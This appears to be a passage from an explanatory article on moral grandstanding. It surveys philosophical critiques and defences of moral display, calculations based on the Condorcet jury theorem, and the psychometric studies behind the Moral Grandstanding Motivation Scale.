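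Berstler argues more generally that Tosi and Warmke's objections often apply to only some of what they define as grandstanding. Westra has a similar complaint about their examples. The first explicit case in the book is a statement by the film producer Harvey Weinstein, who promised to redouble his work for progressive causes shortly after he was exposed as a serial sexual harasser and rapist. Westra argues that the statement was repugnant because of what Weinstein had done and because he failed to apologise properly. It hardly matters that he was also grandstanding, so the case does little to show whether grandstanding is wrong in itself.

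### What the act shows about character

In their argument about character, Tosi and Warmke criticize the grandstander's motive. They suggest that a virtuous person joins a moral discussion to help others think, or because she cares about what is true and right, while a grandstander makes a grave matter partly about himself. In their example, a group of acquaintances compete to be the most offended by a historic injustice, and it is hard to admire any of them. Their essay in The Philosopher develops a version inspired by Nietzsche, in which excellent people pursue worthwhile achievements and have no interest in using moral talk as an easy substitute.

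Tosi and Warmke describe the grandstander's motivation as largely egoistic, but by their definition the wish for recognition need not be her strongest motive. Berstler considers someone who condemns sexual harassment on Twitter because it is the right thing to do and also because she wants her colleagues to know that she opposes it. She would be disappointed if they thought no better of her, partly because she thinks people should respect anyone who speaks out. She counts as a grandstander, yet calling her self-absorbed seems harsh. The charge of self-absorption is much stronger against people who speak mainly for recognition.

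Tosi and Warmke don't conclude that grandstanders are bad people, since everyone has flaws and grandstanding is not obviously worse than many others.

### Dissent and changing one's mind

In their 2021 article, Tosi and Warmke argue that grandstanding also threatens free expression. In their view, someone who would lose her friends or her job by voicing an opinion is not free to voice it, even if she faces no legal penalty. Where grandstanding is common and rewarded, they argue, people face worse consequences for criticising popular views, exploring unfamiliar ones or admitting that they have changed their minds. Their argument concerns grandstanding as a common practice, since a lone grandstander in a tolerant group would hardly have this effect.

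Their reasoning is about incentives. Imagine a campaign for rent control whose members win admiration by denouncing landlords. One member has read that rent control reduces the supply of housing. If she says so, the others can display their commitment by correcting her, and anyone who lets the remark pass may look half-hearted, so she will probably keep quiet. Opponents are unlikely to help, because they have their own audiences to impress and can do it more easily by attacking a caricature of the campaign.

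This is compatible with the argument about polarization, in which grandstanders race towards new positions, if a group rewards movement in only one direction. A campaigner might then gain status by demanding that the state seize empty flats, but not by asking whether rent control works. Tosi and Warmke allow that some groups admire a devil's advocate, and in those groups a wish for status could produce more criticism. They think such groups are uncommon because shared moral convictions hold most groups together.

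They expect the largest effect on people who change their minds. Unlike a critic who still professes loyalty to the cause, a convert has admitted to leaving it, and research on the "black sheep effect" suggests that people judge a disloyal member of their own group more harshly than an outsider. Studies of politicians offer some support. The University of Utah reports that Kreps and her colleagues presented people with leaders who changed position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage after taking either a moral or a pragmatic stand. Those who took a moral stand looked inspiring at first, but looked worse than the pragmatic leaders after changing their minds.

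Fritz (2023), in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, objects that these studies leave out details people normally use to tell a real change of mind from pandering. The penalty also isn't specific to grandstanding, because it followed from taking a moral stand, which sincere leaders do too.

The wider argument has the same weakness. In a 2017 survey by Gallup and the Knight Foundation, 61% of American college students said their campus climate prevented people from speaking freely, up from 54% a year earlier. Many students evidently felt pressure, but the survey didn't measure how much of it came from people seeking status. Blackford, in The Philosophers' Magazine, agrees that the more destructive kinds of grandstanding can intimidate less confident speakers into silence. But he also thinks zealotry is common, and dissenters have as much to fear from zealots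 who are sincere as from those who are vain.

### Withholding recognition

Tosi and Warmke accept that grandstanding sometimes does good. It can create pressure for reform when an abuse would otherwise escape attention, or give a divided group a position to rally around. They imagine a listless teenager who looks into Ralph Nader's presidential campaign because of a grandstanding singer in an activist punk band, and develops a lifelong interest in political philosophy. But they argue that such acts may still contribute to the harms, and that people with worse aims will copy a method that works. These arguments don't establish that the harms outweigh the benefits, and Neil Levy and Westra have since defended moral display at greater length.

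Tosi and Warmke also don't think that their case justifies calling people out for grandstanding. The accuser usually doesn't know enough about the speaker's motives, and the speaker will probably return the charge. In the 2017 essay they call their argument "a cause for self-reflection, not a call to arms". The 2020 book is less strict, and suggests that people should sometimes respond to obvious grandstanding by publicly accusing the speaker of covering up his own bad behaviour. Blackford objects that this would encourage more grandstanding.

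Their main remedy is for audiences to stop giving grandstanders the recognition they seek. They expect that once enough people know about grandstanding, it will impress fewer of them and speakers will have less reason to do it. Warmke would like grandstanding to become embarrassing. He also offers advice to people who notice that they want this recognition themselves. He often saves a post as a draft, returns to it 15 minutes later and decides not to publish it. He says people who still want status can at least earn it usefully by helping at a soup kitchen and posting a photo of themselves there.

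The remedy of withholding admiration from grandstanders seems to require audiences to identify them, which Flowerree and Satta argue they cannot reliably do. They think people should, by default, avoid concluding that others are grandstanding. Someone who withholds admiration from suspected grandstanders would also withhold it from some sincere speakers, probably most often those on the other side.

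An audience could avoid this problem by giving nobody extra credit for moral display. By Tosi and Warmke's test, this would not disappoint most speakers who are not grandstanding. A nurse who reports neglect at her hospital can do without admiration, but she needs people to investigate. Her listeners would have to ignore how good she seems but, unlike cynics, still take her claim seriously.

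## The case for moral display, and for leaving motives out of it

In *Virtue Signalling Is Virtuous* (2020), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that moral display gives listeners useful information about whom to trust and what to believe. He uses the popular term "virtue signalling" but accepts Tosi and Warmke's account of what grandstanders do, so he is defending speakers who want recognition as well as those who don't. Westra also defends grandstanders, because he thinks they spread new moral norms. Flowerree and Satta argue that people should usually stop trying to decide who is grandstanding, and their case doesn't depend on whether grandstanding is harmful.

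### Signals of commitment

Tosi and Warmke hold that public moral talk exists mainly to improve people's beliefs or the world. In a short version of his argument for Aeon magazine, Levy replies that they give no evidence that this is its main purpose. He thinks people may also need moral talk to show one another that they will follow shared rules.

They need to show this because cooperation is risky. A business partner may take the profits and leave someone else with the costs. In a village everyone soon hears who cheats, but people in a large society deal with strangers and can go elsewhere when they get a bad reputation. Levy compares this problem to one that animals solve by signalling. A gazelle that sees a predator may leap straight up with stiff legs, which biologists call stotting. Only a fit animal can do this well, so the predator learns that the chase would be hard and may look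 for easier prey.

Some signals are reliable because they take a lot of resources to produce, like the peacock's tail, which a weaker bird could not grow and carry. Others, which Levy calls credibility-enhancing displays, are reliable because they would harm only an insincere signaller. An animal that ignores a nearby intruder shows its group that it thinks the intruder is harmless, since otherwise it would be putting itself in danger. Religious people send both kinds of signal when they fast or give away part of their income. Levy mentions the Quaker business people of the early industrial revolution, who trusted one another partly because belonging to the Society of Friends showed a willingness to follow its code. He suggests that secular moral claims come to play the same role as societies become less religious.

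Making a moral claim usually demands much less of a person than fasting does. Fanciullo and Hill, in *What's Wrong With Virtue Signaling?*, quote the two costs Levy has in mind. Strong emotion shows in blushing and other reactions that are hard to fake, and a speaker who takes a moral position invites condemnation if she later violates it. But nobody can see a blush in a social media post, and the speaker risks condemnation only if someone is watching what she does afterwards. If a man's friends already support a boycott of a product he never bought, he gives up nothing by calling for it too.

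Levy later made a similar point in *Intellectual Virtue Signalling*, where he accepts that displaying virtue to like-minded followers online requires no sacrifice and is hard to do credibly. He still considers it mostly harmless because nobody would mistake a slogan for an argument, so people can become cynical about slogans without becoming cynical about serious moral discussion. He worries more about people who show off their intellect, such as those who began presenting themselves as experts on Russian military doctrine when Russia invaded Ukraine. They write at length and give real arguments, which makes their wish for attention harder to see. With this view, Levy answers part of Tosi and Warmke's case but weakens his own, because a display that requires no sacrifice gives strangers very little evidence that the speaker will keep her word.

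Levy admits that some people display virtues they lack, much as harmless hoverflies imitate wasps. He argues that imitation is worthwhile only while enough signals are honest for others to heed them, and concludes that most people who signal virtue are probably not hypocrites. This doesn't follow, because a bird may do well to avoid every striped insect even if most are hoverflies, since a sting is much worse than a missed meal. An employer who is terrified of hiring a bigot may likewise reward displays of tolerance even if most of them are empty.

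What moral talk does may also differ from what it ought to do. A reader of Levy's piece objected that signalling to one's own group might benefit the group at the expense of outsiders. Levy answered that his claim about function was empirical, and could be true whether the effects were good or bad. But in the piece itself he had called signalling a "justifying" function of moral talk, and he needs this stronger claim to show that grandstanders don't abuse moral talk. A practice can serve this kind of function without being justified by it. Hazing, for example, also tests newcomers' commitment to a group.

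Fanciullo and Hill object that Levy's examples support norm signalling, their term for any expression of commitment to a norm, rather than virtue signalling. They define virtue signalling as norm signalling by someone who also has the recognition desire. A woman who fasts for Ramadan shows her commitment whether or not she wants anyone to admire her, and a peacock signals its qualities though it presumably can't want recognition for them. If others learn whom to trust from the commitment, the speaker's wish for credit adds nothing to what they learn.

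### Confidence and numbers as evidence

Tosi and Warmke complain that people who adopt a view to impress their group change their minds without any new evidence about the question. Levy replies that other people's views are evidence, and that it is rational to respond to them. He thinks moral display supplies this higher-order evidence by showing how many people hold a view and how confident they are.

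He starts with non-moral cases. A traveller looking for the railway station will follow someone who says it is two blocks ahead and then right, but will ask again if the answer is "I think it might be down that street?" Two friends, Anika and Bindi, often split a restaurant bill, and when they have disagreed in the past, each has been right about half the time. Tonight Anika thinks they each owe $43, and Bindi thinks $45. Both should become less certain. If several other competent people also get $43, Bindi should probably give way.

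Levy thinks the same holds for moral questions. Piling on shows how many people share a judgment, and expressing outrage shows how sure they are. A woman whose three friends all firmly reject her view of abortion has some reason to reconsider it, even before hearing their arguments. Piling on can therefore be useful even when it adds no new reasons. Levy adds that the signals must be honest on the whole, so that the outrage people express somewhat reliably reflects how wrong they think the act was.

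Fanciullo and Hill accept the restaurant case but think grandstanders are different, because someone who wants to impress a group has a reason to sound confident whatever the evidence. In their version of the case, the people who check the bill share in the waiters' tips, agree on a figure among themselves and make a show of outrage about it. Anyone who knew this would give their agreement little weight.

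Fanciullo and Hill also sort grandstanders by sincerity. Cold-hearted ones don't believe what they say, half-hearted ones hardly care, and whole-hearted ones believe it but also want the credit. Levy's honesty condition excludes the first two groups. Fanciullo and Hill concede that the testimony of whole-hearted grandstanders has some value, though they expect many of them to be overconfident. But a listener can seldom tell the groups apart, so where grandstanding is common, she has to give less weight to everyone's testimony, including that of people who aren't grandstanding.

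### When agreement adds nothing

The number of people who hold a view also matters less when they have copied one another. The mathematical basis for this is the Condorcet jury theorem. If each member of a group has a better than even chance of judging correctly, and the members judge independently of one another, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows (List and Pettit 2003, *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls the message of such theorems optimistic, but only "in suitable circumstances".

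Suppose that eleven people are judging whether a company treated its workers unjustly, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least six of them are, which has a probability of

Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11,

or about 75%. With 101 such people it would be about 98%. But if ten of the eleven simply repeat what the first one said, the majority is right only when she is, which is 60% of the time. Her ten supporters have added nothing. Even a few copiers do a lot of damage:

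| People who copy the first speaker | Chance that the majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 4 | 62% |
| 5 or more | 60% |

Five copiers are enough because, with the first speaker, they make up six of the eleven votes. The other five people cannot change the result, even if they have thought carefully about the question.

A majority is also reliable only if each person is more likely to be right than wrong. If each person had a 40% chance of being right, eleven independent people would reach a correct majority 25% of the time, and a larger group would do worse. On a disputed moral question, nobody can easily check whether people's chances of being right are above 50%.

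In *Virtue Signalling and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Hill and Garner argue that people who display their virtue are probably not independent enough for the theorem to apply. They imagine that one diner works out a tip of $42 and her companion believes her. If both then tell someone else $42, their answers rest on a single calculation, and it would be a mistake to count it twice.

Some people conform by hiding their real views, which Kuran calls preference falsification. Hill and Garner cite surveys that compared answers to direct and indirect questions, the latter letting people express a view without openly admitting to it. In one, by Gilens, Sniderman and Kuklinski, about 30% of Americans concealed their opposition to affirmative action (41% of liberals and 14% of conservatives). In another, by Alexander Janus, only 26% of liberals openly said they wanted to restrict immigration, compared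 with 71% when asked indirectly.

Others conform sincerely. In Solomon Asch's experiments on judging the length of lines, people made mistakes 1% of the time when they answered without hearing a group's view, but 37% of the time after several of Asch's assistants agreed on a wrong answer. A 2012 study by Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka found a similar effect on moral judgments. When the researchers' assistants disagreed with participants in a group, 80% of the participants modified their views, and they did not return to their original views when they answered privately afterwards. They apparently came to believe what the group said, so their agreement was honest, but it is still not independent evidence.

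None of this research identified people who were grandstanding. Hill and Garner treat liberals as the stereotypical virtue signallers, though they say their argument doesn't depend on this. The stereotype may reflect who gets accused of virtue signalling more than who does it. The surveys were also anonymous, so Hill and Garner have to assume that people who hide their views from a pollster will also hide them from their friends, which seems likely. But they conclude only that nobody has shown that grandstanders are independent enough, and that anyone who relies on the theorem has to show it.

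The theorem is not the only way in which numbers can count, however. Levy argues that people almost never copy blindly. Even young children will reject an implausible claim from a parent and accept a more plausible one from a stranger. A person who repeats only the claims that seem plausible to her does add something. Suppose the first speaker has a 60% chance of being right, and ten people hear her. Each of them endorses a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 80% of the time, so they are not very discriminating. If all ten endorse what she said, the odds that it is true become

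(0.6/0.4) × (0.9/0.8)¹⁰ ≈ 4.9,

which is a probability of about 83%. If they endorsed true and false claims equally often, it would stay at 60%.

This calculation supports Levy's argument, but its assumptions often fail on social media. Each of the ten has to respond to the speaker without being swayed by the other nine. The observer also has to know how many people heard the claim and kept quiet, which social networks don't show, since ten endorsements from ten listeners are much stronger evidence than ten from ten thousand. Hill and Garner make a related point about the slogan "Defund the police", which had very visible supporters in June 2020. If the number of supporters is evidence, so is the number of quiet opponents. Support for the idea peaked at 31% of Americans, with 58% opposed, and had fallen to 18% by March 2021.

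### How grandstanders spread norms

Westra has a different defence. He points out that many harmful practices survive because everyone expects everyone else to follow them, even though people know the arguments against them. He uses the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition of a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow if they believe that most people in their reference network follow it and think that one ought to. A person's reference network is the people whose behaviour and opinions matter to their decision.

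Both beliefs are necessary. A traveller who sees a line of people at a bus stop will usually join it. She wouldn't if she thought they had lined up by chance, or if everyone approved of queuing but nobody did it. Her own opinion of queuing hardly matters.

Westra takes his historical example, duelling, from Kwame Anthony Appiah's book *The Honor Code*. British gentlemen of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries knew the legal, religious and moral objections to duelling but still fought duels, because a man who refused lost his honour. In a will written the night before his fatal duel, one of them asked God to pardon him for the "irreligious step" he was about to take. According to Appiah, duelling ended when gentlemen came to see it as vulgar. He partly credits popular newspapers, whose comments and cartoons exposed the custom to the judgment of ordinary people.

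Grandstanders can help bring about such a change in three steps. Sincere campaigners first propose a new norm. People who want to look good then take it up, announce that they follow it and shame those who don't. Finally, many more people notice what their peers now seem to expect and begin to conform. A person may play more than one of these parts.

Westra thinks this may have happened with flying. Frequent air travel used to look normal or even glamorous. Climate campaigners began to "flight-shame" people who flew a lot, and encouraged others to take "train-pride" in travelling by rail. People could then gain admiration by not flying and saying so, or by criticising those who flew. The hope of admiration also partly compensates people who give up flying, who lose holidays and may annoy their friends. Air travel fell in several countries at about the same time. Westra doesn't show that the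 campaign caused the fall, or how many of those who joined in wanted recognition, so the example only illustrates his mechanism.

Westra argues that better beliefs can follow even if people at first stop flying only because of what others might think, which may seem a shallow kind of progress. Some people already believe that flying is wrong but don't want to seem priggish, and a new norm against flying lets them turn down a trip without embarrassment. Others dismissed the arguments because accepting them would have meant changing their lives, and under the norm they have less reason to dismiss them. Children who grow up with the norm may come to hold it as a moral conviction.

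If Westra is right about how norms spread, Levy's argument from numbers is much weaker. As Hill and Garner point out, only the first campaigners need to have thought about the question independently. People who want status follow them, and the public follows the people who want status. A thousand posts against flying therefore reflect far fewer than a thousand independent judgments that flying is wrong. They can still be good evidence of how people will react to somebody who flies, because the posts are themselves reactions, whatever motivated them. They mislead only about what people privately think. A group could even obey a norm that none of its members believes in, a situation Bicchieri calls pluralistic ignorance.

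### Does the wish for credit do any good?

Fanciullo and Hill reply to Westra with the same distinction they use against Levy. They argue that the public changes its behaviour because it learns about the norm, and that it could learn about the norm from people with no interest in looking good. They conclude that virtue signalling "simply isn't needed" beyond the norm signalling it contains.

This reply misses part of Westra's point. It compares the grandstander with someone who speaks up just as often but doesn't care about recognition. Westra thinks such people are rare, and that many who joined the campaign against flying would otherwise have said nothing. Fanciullo and Hill concede that the campaign might have been slower without them, or might not have happened. So the wish for credit may be why many people speak up, even though it gives listeners no extra information.

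Their other reply, which is more damaging, is that bad norms can spread in the same way. They imagine a group of religious conservatives, most of whom want to ban abortion after 22 weeks, with a few exceptions. A member who wants admiration proposes ten weeks, and another outdoes her by demanding a ban from conception with no exceptions. Some members are persuaded, and the group's position hardens. Fanciullo and Hill regard this as moral regression. Readers who disagree can substitute any cause they think mistaken. If people move towards whatever their group admires, the results would be good on the whole only by luck.

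Westra could accept all of this, since he says virtue signalling can spread both good norms and bad ones. But to call it an asset, he needs some reason to expect that the good norms will do better. He offers two checks on grandstanders, one of which is the charge of hypocrisy. In 2020, when individuals and companies declared their support for Black Lives Matter, other users dug up evidence of their past racist behaviour or policies and asked "This you?" The risk of being exposed in this way encourages people to practise what they preach, but it does so whatever they preach, so it helps to establish bad norms as well as good ones.

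The other check is what psychologists call epistemic vigilance. People are lazy about examining their own reasoning but quite good at finding faults in other people's. A speaker who wants to look good also wants to look sensible, so she has to avoid claims her audience would find absurd. This could favour better norms, because bad ones should be harder to defend. The check is weakest when her audience already agrees with her. Westra admits that a dubious claim about the other side may not hurt a speaker's standing among her allies, and Hill and Garner stress that people are much better at seeing flaws in their rivals' views than in their own.

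Westra answers that political loyalty doesn't stop careful thinkers from reasoning well. He cites an experiment by Bago and colleagues in which people got better at spotting fake news when they had a chance to deliberate, whether or not the news suited their politics. But a fake headline makes a false factual claim, which people can often recognise from what they know about the world. They have no comparable test for a norm about abortion or flying. As Fanciullo and Hill say, whether grandstanders spread more good norms than bad ones remains an empirical question.

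Hill and Garner think the harm may outweigh the benefit even when the norm is good. People who are treated as moral outcasts for their views on guns will not cooperate in good faith on taxes, so a group that wins one argument can lose the trust it needs for the next. They cite research suggesting that dislike of political correctness made some people more willing to support Donald Trump. This is at best indirect evidence, since political correctness and grandstanding overlap but are not the same.

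### Responding to what people say

Levy, Westra and their critics all ask what follows when speakers want recognition. Flowerree and Satta think people in a moral discussion should mostly avoid this question, mainly because listeners usually can't answer it. They use two invented cases to show how listeners get it wrong.

The less someone knows about a speaker's life, the fewer reasons he can think of for what the speaker says, and the more certain he may feel that the speaker is showing off. For example, Jim isn't much worried about the climate. His brother-in-law Dan tells people off for putting recyclable things in the trash, and recently posted that he was disgusted by everyone's apathy about the planet. Jim can't think of any reason to write such a thing except to get attention, so he concludes that Dan is a grandstander. But Dan's parents taught him to care for the environment, his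 sister is an environmental lawyer, and he wrote the post in exasperation after reading a series of articles about indifference to climate change. Social media make this problem worse, because a post meant for close friends also reaches relatives and colleagues who haven't followed the conversation. Researchers call this context collapse.

People can make this mistake even about those who share their politics. Neha and Divya are colleagues who both support Black Lives Matter. Neha has heard Black friends say that actions matter more than words, so she gives money and rarely posts about it. She suspects Divya, who posts constantly, of posting for show. Divya also gives money, without mentioning it, and she posts because her own Black friends have said that silence is a form of complicity.

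Flowerree and Satta allow exceptions to their default rule against concluding that someone is grandstanding. A person may know a close friend well enough to tell, and a victim of abuse may not owe her abuser the usual charity. Hypocrisy can also be evidence, but it is less conclusive than it looks. If Adam often condemns infidelity and turns out to be cheating on his wife, he may have spoken from guilt or to avoid suspicion. His infidelity also matters much more than any desire for admiration.

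They want people to respond to the reasons a speaker gives instead of guessing at her motives. If she says a universal basic income would cost too much, others can discuss how to pay for it, but they shouldn't tell her that she must not care about the poor, because that is insulting and has no bearing on whether the policy is affordable. People may still object to conduct that anyone can observe, such as interrupting or sneering, and they need not take a speaker at face value when they can tell she is insincere.

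Two further examples suggest that conduct matters more than motive. Suppose a million people sign a petition for clean water in Flint, Michigan, and half of them do it to impress potential romantic partners. That half has probably harmed no one. Now suppose a million people send abuse to somebody who posted a photo of a meal at Chick-fil-A, and half of them do it to look culturally sensitive. Both halves have done harm, though their motives differed.

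This approach works quite well for the forms of grandstanding that Tosi and Warmke describe. When Biff demands that the senator lose her seat, Ann can ask which facts would justify that. When somebody is outraged that the president saluted while holding a coffee cup, others can ask who was harmed. Listeners can ask these questions whether the speaker is a vain person, a sincere zealot or an AI system that may have no desires.

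Berstler points out that the typical abusive speaker wants to dominate others, not merely to have them think well of him. Listeners can object to the abuse without determining why the speaker does it.

### The charge as a way to dismiss people

A listener who calls someone a grandstander or a virtue signaller changes the subject from the claim to the person who made it. Levy notes that the accuser thereby does the same thing he accuses the other person of, and may be signalling his own virtue to a different audience. His examples of such accusations include the journalist Piers Morgan calling the actress Jameela Jamil a "pathetic virtue-signalling twerp" and the author Bjorn Lomborg describing vegetarianism as virtue signalling. Some vegetarians surely do enjoy feeling superior, but that has no bearing on whether farms treat animals cruelly.

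Westra warns that people can use the label to silence legitimate moral concerns. He considers this a form of testimonial injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for giving a speaker too little credit because of prejudice. Flowerree and Satta, in *Virtue Signaling and Moral Discourse*, suspect that judging others to be virtue signallers does more harm than virtue signalling itself.

False accusations could outnumber true ones even when the reader is fairly perceptive. Suppose 20 of every 100 angry moral posts are grandstanding, and a reader detects 70% of these but also wrongly suspects 30% of the rest. She will correctly identify 14 grandstanders and accuse 24 innocent people, so nearly two in three of her accusations will be false.

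### What Tosi and Warmke can answer

Tosi and Warmke agree with much of this, and admit that spotting grandstanders "is not like issuing speeding tickets". They can also say their argument is mainly for speakers. Dan may not fully know why he wrote his post, but he knows more than Jim does. He can ask himself whether he would be disappointed if nobody thought better of him for it, without anyone accusing him of anything.

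They also don't need to identify individual grandstanders to argue that there are many. Hill and Garner defend their argument in a similar way. If a lot of political talk is grandstanding, that is a reason to be careful about treating many outraged posts as evidence, even if nobody can say which are sincere.

The dispute about harm is narrower than it first appears. Flowerree and Satta argue that grandstanding corrupts a discussion only where people already admire bad behaviour. To impress people who admired fairness and careful reasoning, grandstanders would have to be fair and reason carefully. Tosi and Warmke could accept this, because they too want audiences to admire different things. They disagree with Flowerree and Satta over whether to impose mild sanctions on individuals. Tosi and Warmke's 2020 book sometimes recommends such sanctions, and imposing them requires listeners to guess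 at motives.

Tosi and Warmke have a better answer if, as Berstler suggests, people who want admiration can talk themselves into the views that would earn it. Such a speaker sincerely accepts the reasons she gives, and her listeners can examine each one and find nothing wrong. They may not notice that everyone in the group has been looking for reasons on the same side. To correct for this, they have to seek out the opposing case, and they are more likely to do so if they know what the group rewards.

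Motives also matter when listeners have to rely on someone's word. If five colleagues tell a new employee that a manager is a bully but give no details, she has only their confidence and their number to go on. This is the kind of evidence Levy relies on, and its value depends on why they are saying it. She can still judge it without deciding which of them is vain, by asking whether they formed their opinions separately, whether any of them had something to lose by speaking, and what would have happened to a colleague who defended the manager.

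## Measuring the motive to grandstand

In 2019 Tosi, Warmke and three psychologists, led by Joshua Grubbs, published the Moral Grandstanding Motivation Scale, a questionnaire meant to measure the wish for moral recognition separately from moral talk. Their article, *Moral grandstanding in public discourse*, describes six studies in which nearly 7,000 Americans completed the questionnaire.

Tosi and Warmke helped to design a test of their own theory. The Charles Koch Foundation paid for the studies but, according to *Moral grandstanding in public discourse*, had no part in designing them or deciding to publish. The data are public, so sceptics can rerun the analyses.

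### The ten statements

The researchers treated the wish to grandstand as a personality trait that people have to different degrees. They expected it to have two parts: a desire to be admired (prestige strivings) and a desire to shame or silence opponents (dominance strivings).

A team of psychologists and philosophers wrote 29 statements about holding and sharing moral or political beliefs. Students at a Midwestern university thought about the beliefs they held most strongly, then rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers used factor analysis to find groups of statements that people tended to answer alike. They had decided beforehand to look for two groups and to keep ten statements. They chose the ten partly for statistical reasons and partly because the statements were clear and did not repeat one another.

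Six of the ten statements, such as "My moral/political beliefs should be inspiring to others", measure prestige strivings. The other four, such as one about sharing beliefs "to make people who disagree with me feel bad", measure dominance strivings. A respondent's score on each part is the average of her ratings. In all six studies, people agreed far more with the prestige statements (average score 4.0 to 4.9) than with the dominance statements (2.3 to 2.6).

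In the five later studies, new groups of people answered in the same two-part pattern. The comparative fit index ranged from 0.989 to 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually consider anything above 0.95 good. The two scores correlated weakly, at 0.16 to 0.37, so someone who wants to inspire people may have no wish to shame them. *The Interpersonal Consequences of Moral Grandstanding* found that people perceived prestige-based grandstanding more positively, so audiences also seem to respond to the two differently. But a good fit only shows that people answer the statements within each group, one of six and one of four, similarly. To learn what the statements measure, the researchers had to compare the scores with other measures.

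### Narcissism

The researchers began with narcissism, because narcissistic people tend to seek status. Their questionnaire separated narcissistic extraversion, the grandiose and outgoing side of narcissism, from narcissistic antagonism, the aggressive and exploitative side. They predicted that narcissistic extraversion would correlate with prestige strivings and narcissistic antagonism with dominance strivings.

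| Study | Participants | Correlation of prestige strivings with narcissistic extraversion | Correlation of dominance strivings with narcissistic antagonism | Extra variance in conflict that the scale explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 or 388 students (the article gives both figures) | 0.17 | 0.55 | 5.7% |
| 2 | 356 students | 0.34 | 0.54 | 10.8% |
| 3 | 1,063 adults, matched to the US population | 0.39 | 0.60 | 8.3% |
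| 4 | 2,000 adults, matched to the US population | not measured | not measured | not measured |
| 5 | 499 online workers, of whom 296 returned after a month | 0.36 | 0.71 | 6.1% |
| 6 | 2,519 adults, matched to the US population, of whom 1,776 returned after a week | 0.41 | 0.66 | not comparable |

Both predictions held in every study that tested them. The correlations for dominance are so high that the four statements might measure only a nasty personality. People with high dominance scores were also less agreeable and less conscientious.

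Some of this correlation may come from careless answers. Most people disagree with statements about shaming or exploiting others, so anyone who ticks boxes at random will score unusually high on both dominance strivings and antagonism. In Study 4, the 178 people who said they were not sure which party they belonged to had the highest dominance scores of any group (2.99) and the lowest prestige scores (4.15). Careless answering could explain this, because both averages are closer than any other group's to 4, the midpoint of the scale, which is what random answers would average. These people may instead just be unusual, and it would take an attention check to distinguish the two explanations.

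### Conflict and friendship

The philosophers had predicted that grandstanding would cause trouble, so the researchers asked people how often in the past year they had experienced ten kinds of conflict, such as losing a friend or fighting on social media over moral or political beliefs. People with higher scores on either part of the scale reported more conflict. The last column of the table gives the share of the differences in conflict that the scale explained beyond personality and, in the first three studies, left-right views. In Study 2, for example, these other factors explained 16.8% of the differences, and adding the two scores raised this to 27.6%.

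These are fairly large additions for ten short statements. But the list of conflicts includes trying to convince someone that their beliefs were wrong, which is hardly a conflict and is something anyone who hopes to spread their beliefs will do. Whether prestige or dominance strivings correlated more strongly with conflict also depended on the question. In Study 4, which used a single question covering disagreements as well as conflicts, the correlation was 0.33 for prestige and 0.24 for dominance. In Study 6, which used the ten-item list, it was 0.21 for prestige and 0.38 for dominance.

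People who often talk about politics have more chances to quarrel, whatever their motives. This could explain part of the result for prestige strivings, but probably not the result for dominance strivings. Grubbs, Warmke and colleagues (2020) measured participants' interest in politics in Study 6 of *Moral grandstanding and political polarization*. Participants who were more interested in politics tended to score higher on prestige strivings and lower on dominance strivings, though both correlations were weak.

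Study 5 tested whether the scores predict later conflict. Online workers answered the questionnaire, and a month later the researchers asked them about conflicts during that month. Among people with the same personality scores and the same earlier level of conflict, those one standard deviation higher in dominance strivings reported, on average, 0.224 standard deviations more conflict. Earlier conflict was a much stronger predictor, at 0.58. Prestige strivings did not predict conflict but predicted how often people had grown closer to a friend because of their beliefs, at 0.138 standard deviations.

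In Study 6, dominance and prestige strivings were both associated with having grown closer to a friend, after the researchers controlled for other traits. The association was stronger for dominance (0.17) than for prestige (0.09). Perhaps people who enjoy shaming their opponents make friends with others who enjoy it too.

Dropout is another reason for caution about Study 5. Two in five participants did not return, and those who left had scored higher on both parts of the scale and were more antagonistic. The difference in scores disappeared when the researchers allowed for personality, so they included personality in their predictions. That correction is sensible, but the researchers still don't know how much conflict the missing people had during the month, so the true link with conflict might be stronger or weaker than 0.224. Study 6 had less of this problem, since 70% of participants returned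 and their scores did not differ significantly from those of the people who dropped out.

### A wish for status or a wish to correct people

A scale of grandstanding should measure something different from the general wish for status, which people can also pursue through money or sport. It should also be distinct from social vigilantism, the tendency to correct other people's mistaken beliefs, because a social vigilante may feel a duty to correct others without caring whether they admire her for it. If the scale does measure grandstanding, prestige strivings should be more closely related to the wish for status than to social vigilantism.

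Study 6 found the opposite. Prestige strivings correlated at 0.46 with social vigilantism and at 0.29 with status seeking. Participants answered both questionnaires a week after the grandstanding scale, so timing doesn't explain the gap. The status questionnaire was slightly less reliable, which lowers its correlations, but the usual correction for unreliability gives 0.57 and 0.38, so the gap remains about as large. Dominance strivings correlated almost equally with social vigilantism (0.30) and status seeking (0.28).

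The researchers then used a model to estimate how well each trait predicted the two scores, holding the other traits constant. The estimates are in standard deviations.

| Trait | Prestige strivings | Dominance strivings |
|---|---|---|
| Social vigilantism | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Narcissistic extraversion | 0.37 | −0.04 |
| Narcissistic antagonism | −0.15 | 0.72 |
| Believing that one's peers respect one (general prestige) | 0.10 | −0.11 |
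| General status seeking | −0.04 | −0.06 |

General status seeking predicted neither score, since both figures are too small to distinguish from zero. This is a problem for a scale that defines grandstanding as a way of seeking status, but a smaller one than it seems. Narcissistic people want acclaim, so holding narcissism constant probably removes much of the wish for status as well. The simple correlations, which don't hold narcissism constant, do show a connection with status seeking. In their discussion, the researchers call these correlations large, but at 0.29 and 0.28 they fall just short of the 0.3 required by the standard used.

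The model also differs slightly from the one the researchers registered in advance, which they say they specified by mistake and which fitted the data badly. A programming error left out the questions about a general tendency to dominate people, so the study couldn't show whether dominance strivings differ from ordinary bullying.

With all these traits in the model, people with higher dominance strivings still reported more conflict (0.27), and so did people with higher prestige strivings, though the association was much smaller (0.08). The scale therefore doesn't simply measure social vigilantism or narcissism, although prestige strivings resemble social vigilantism, the urge to correct other people, more closely than they resemble the other traits.

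### Extreme views

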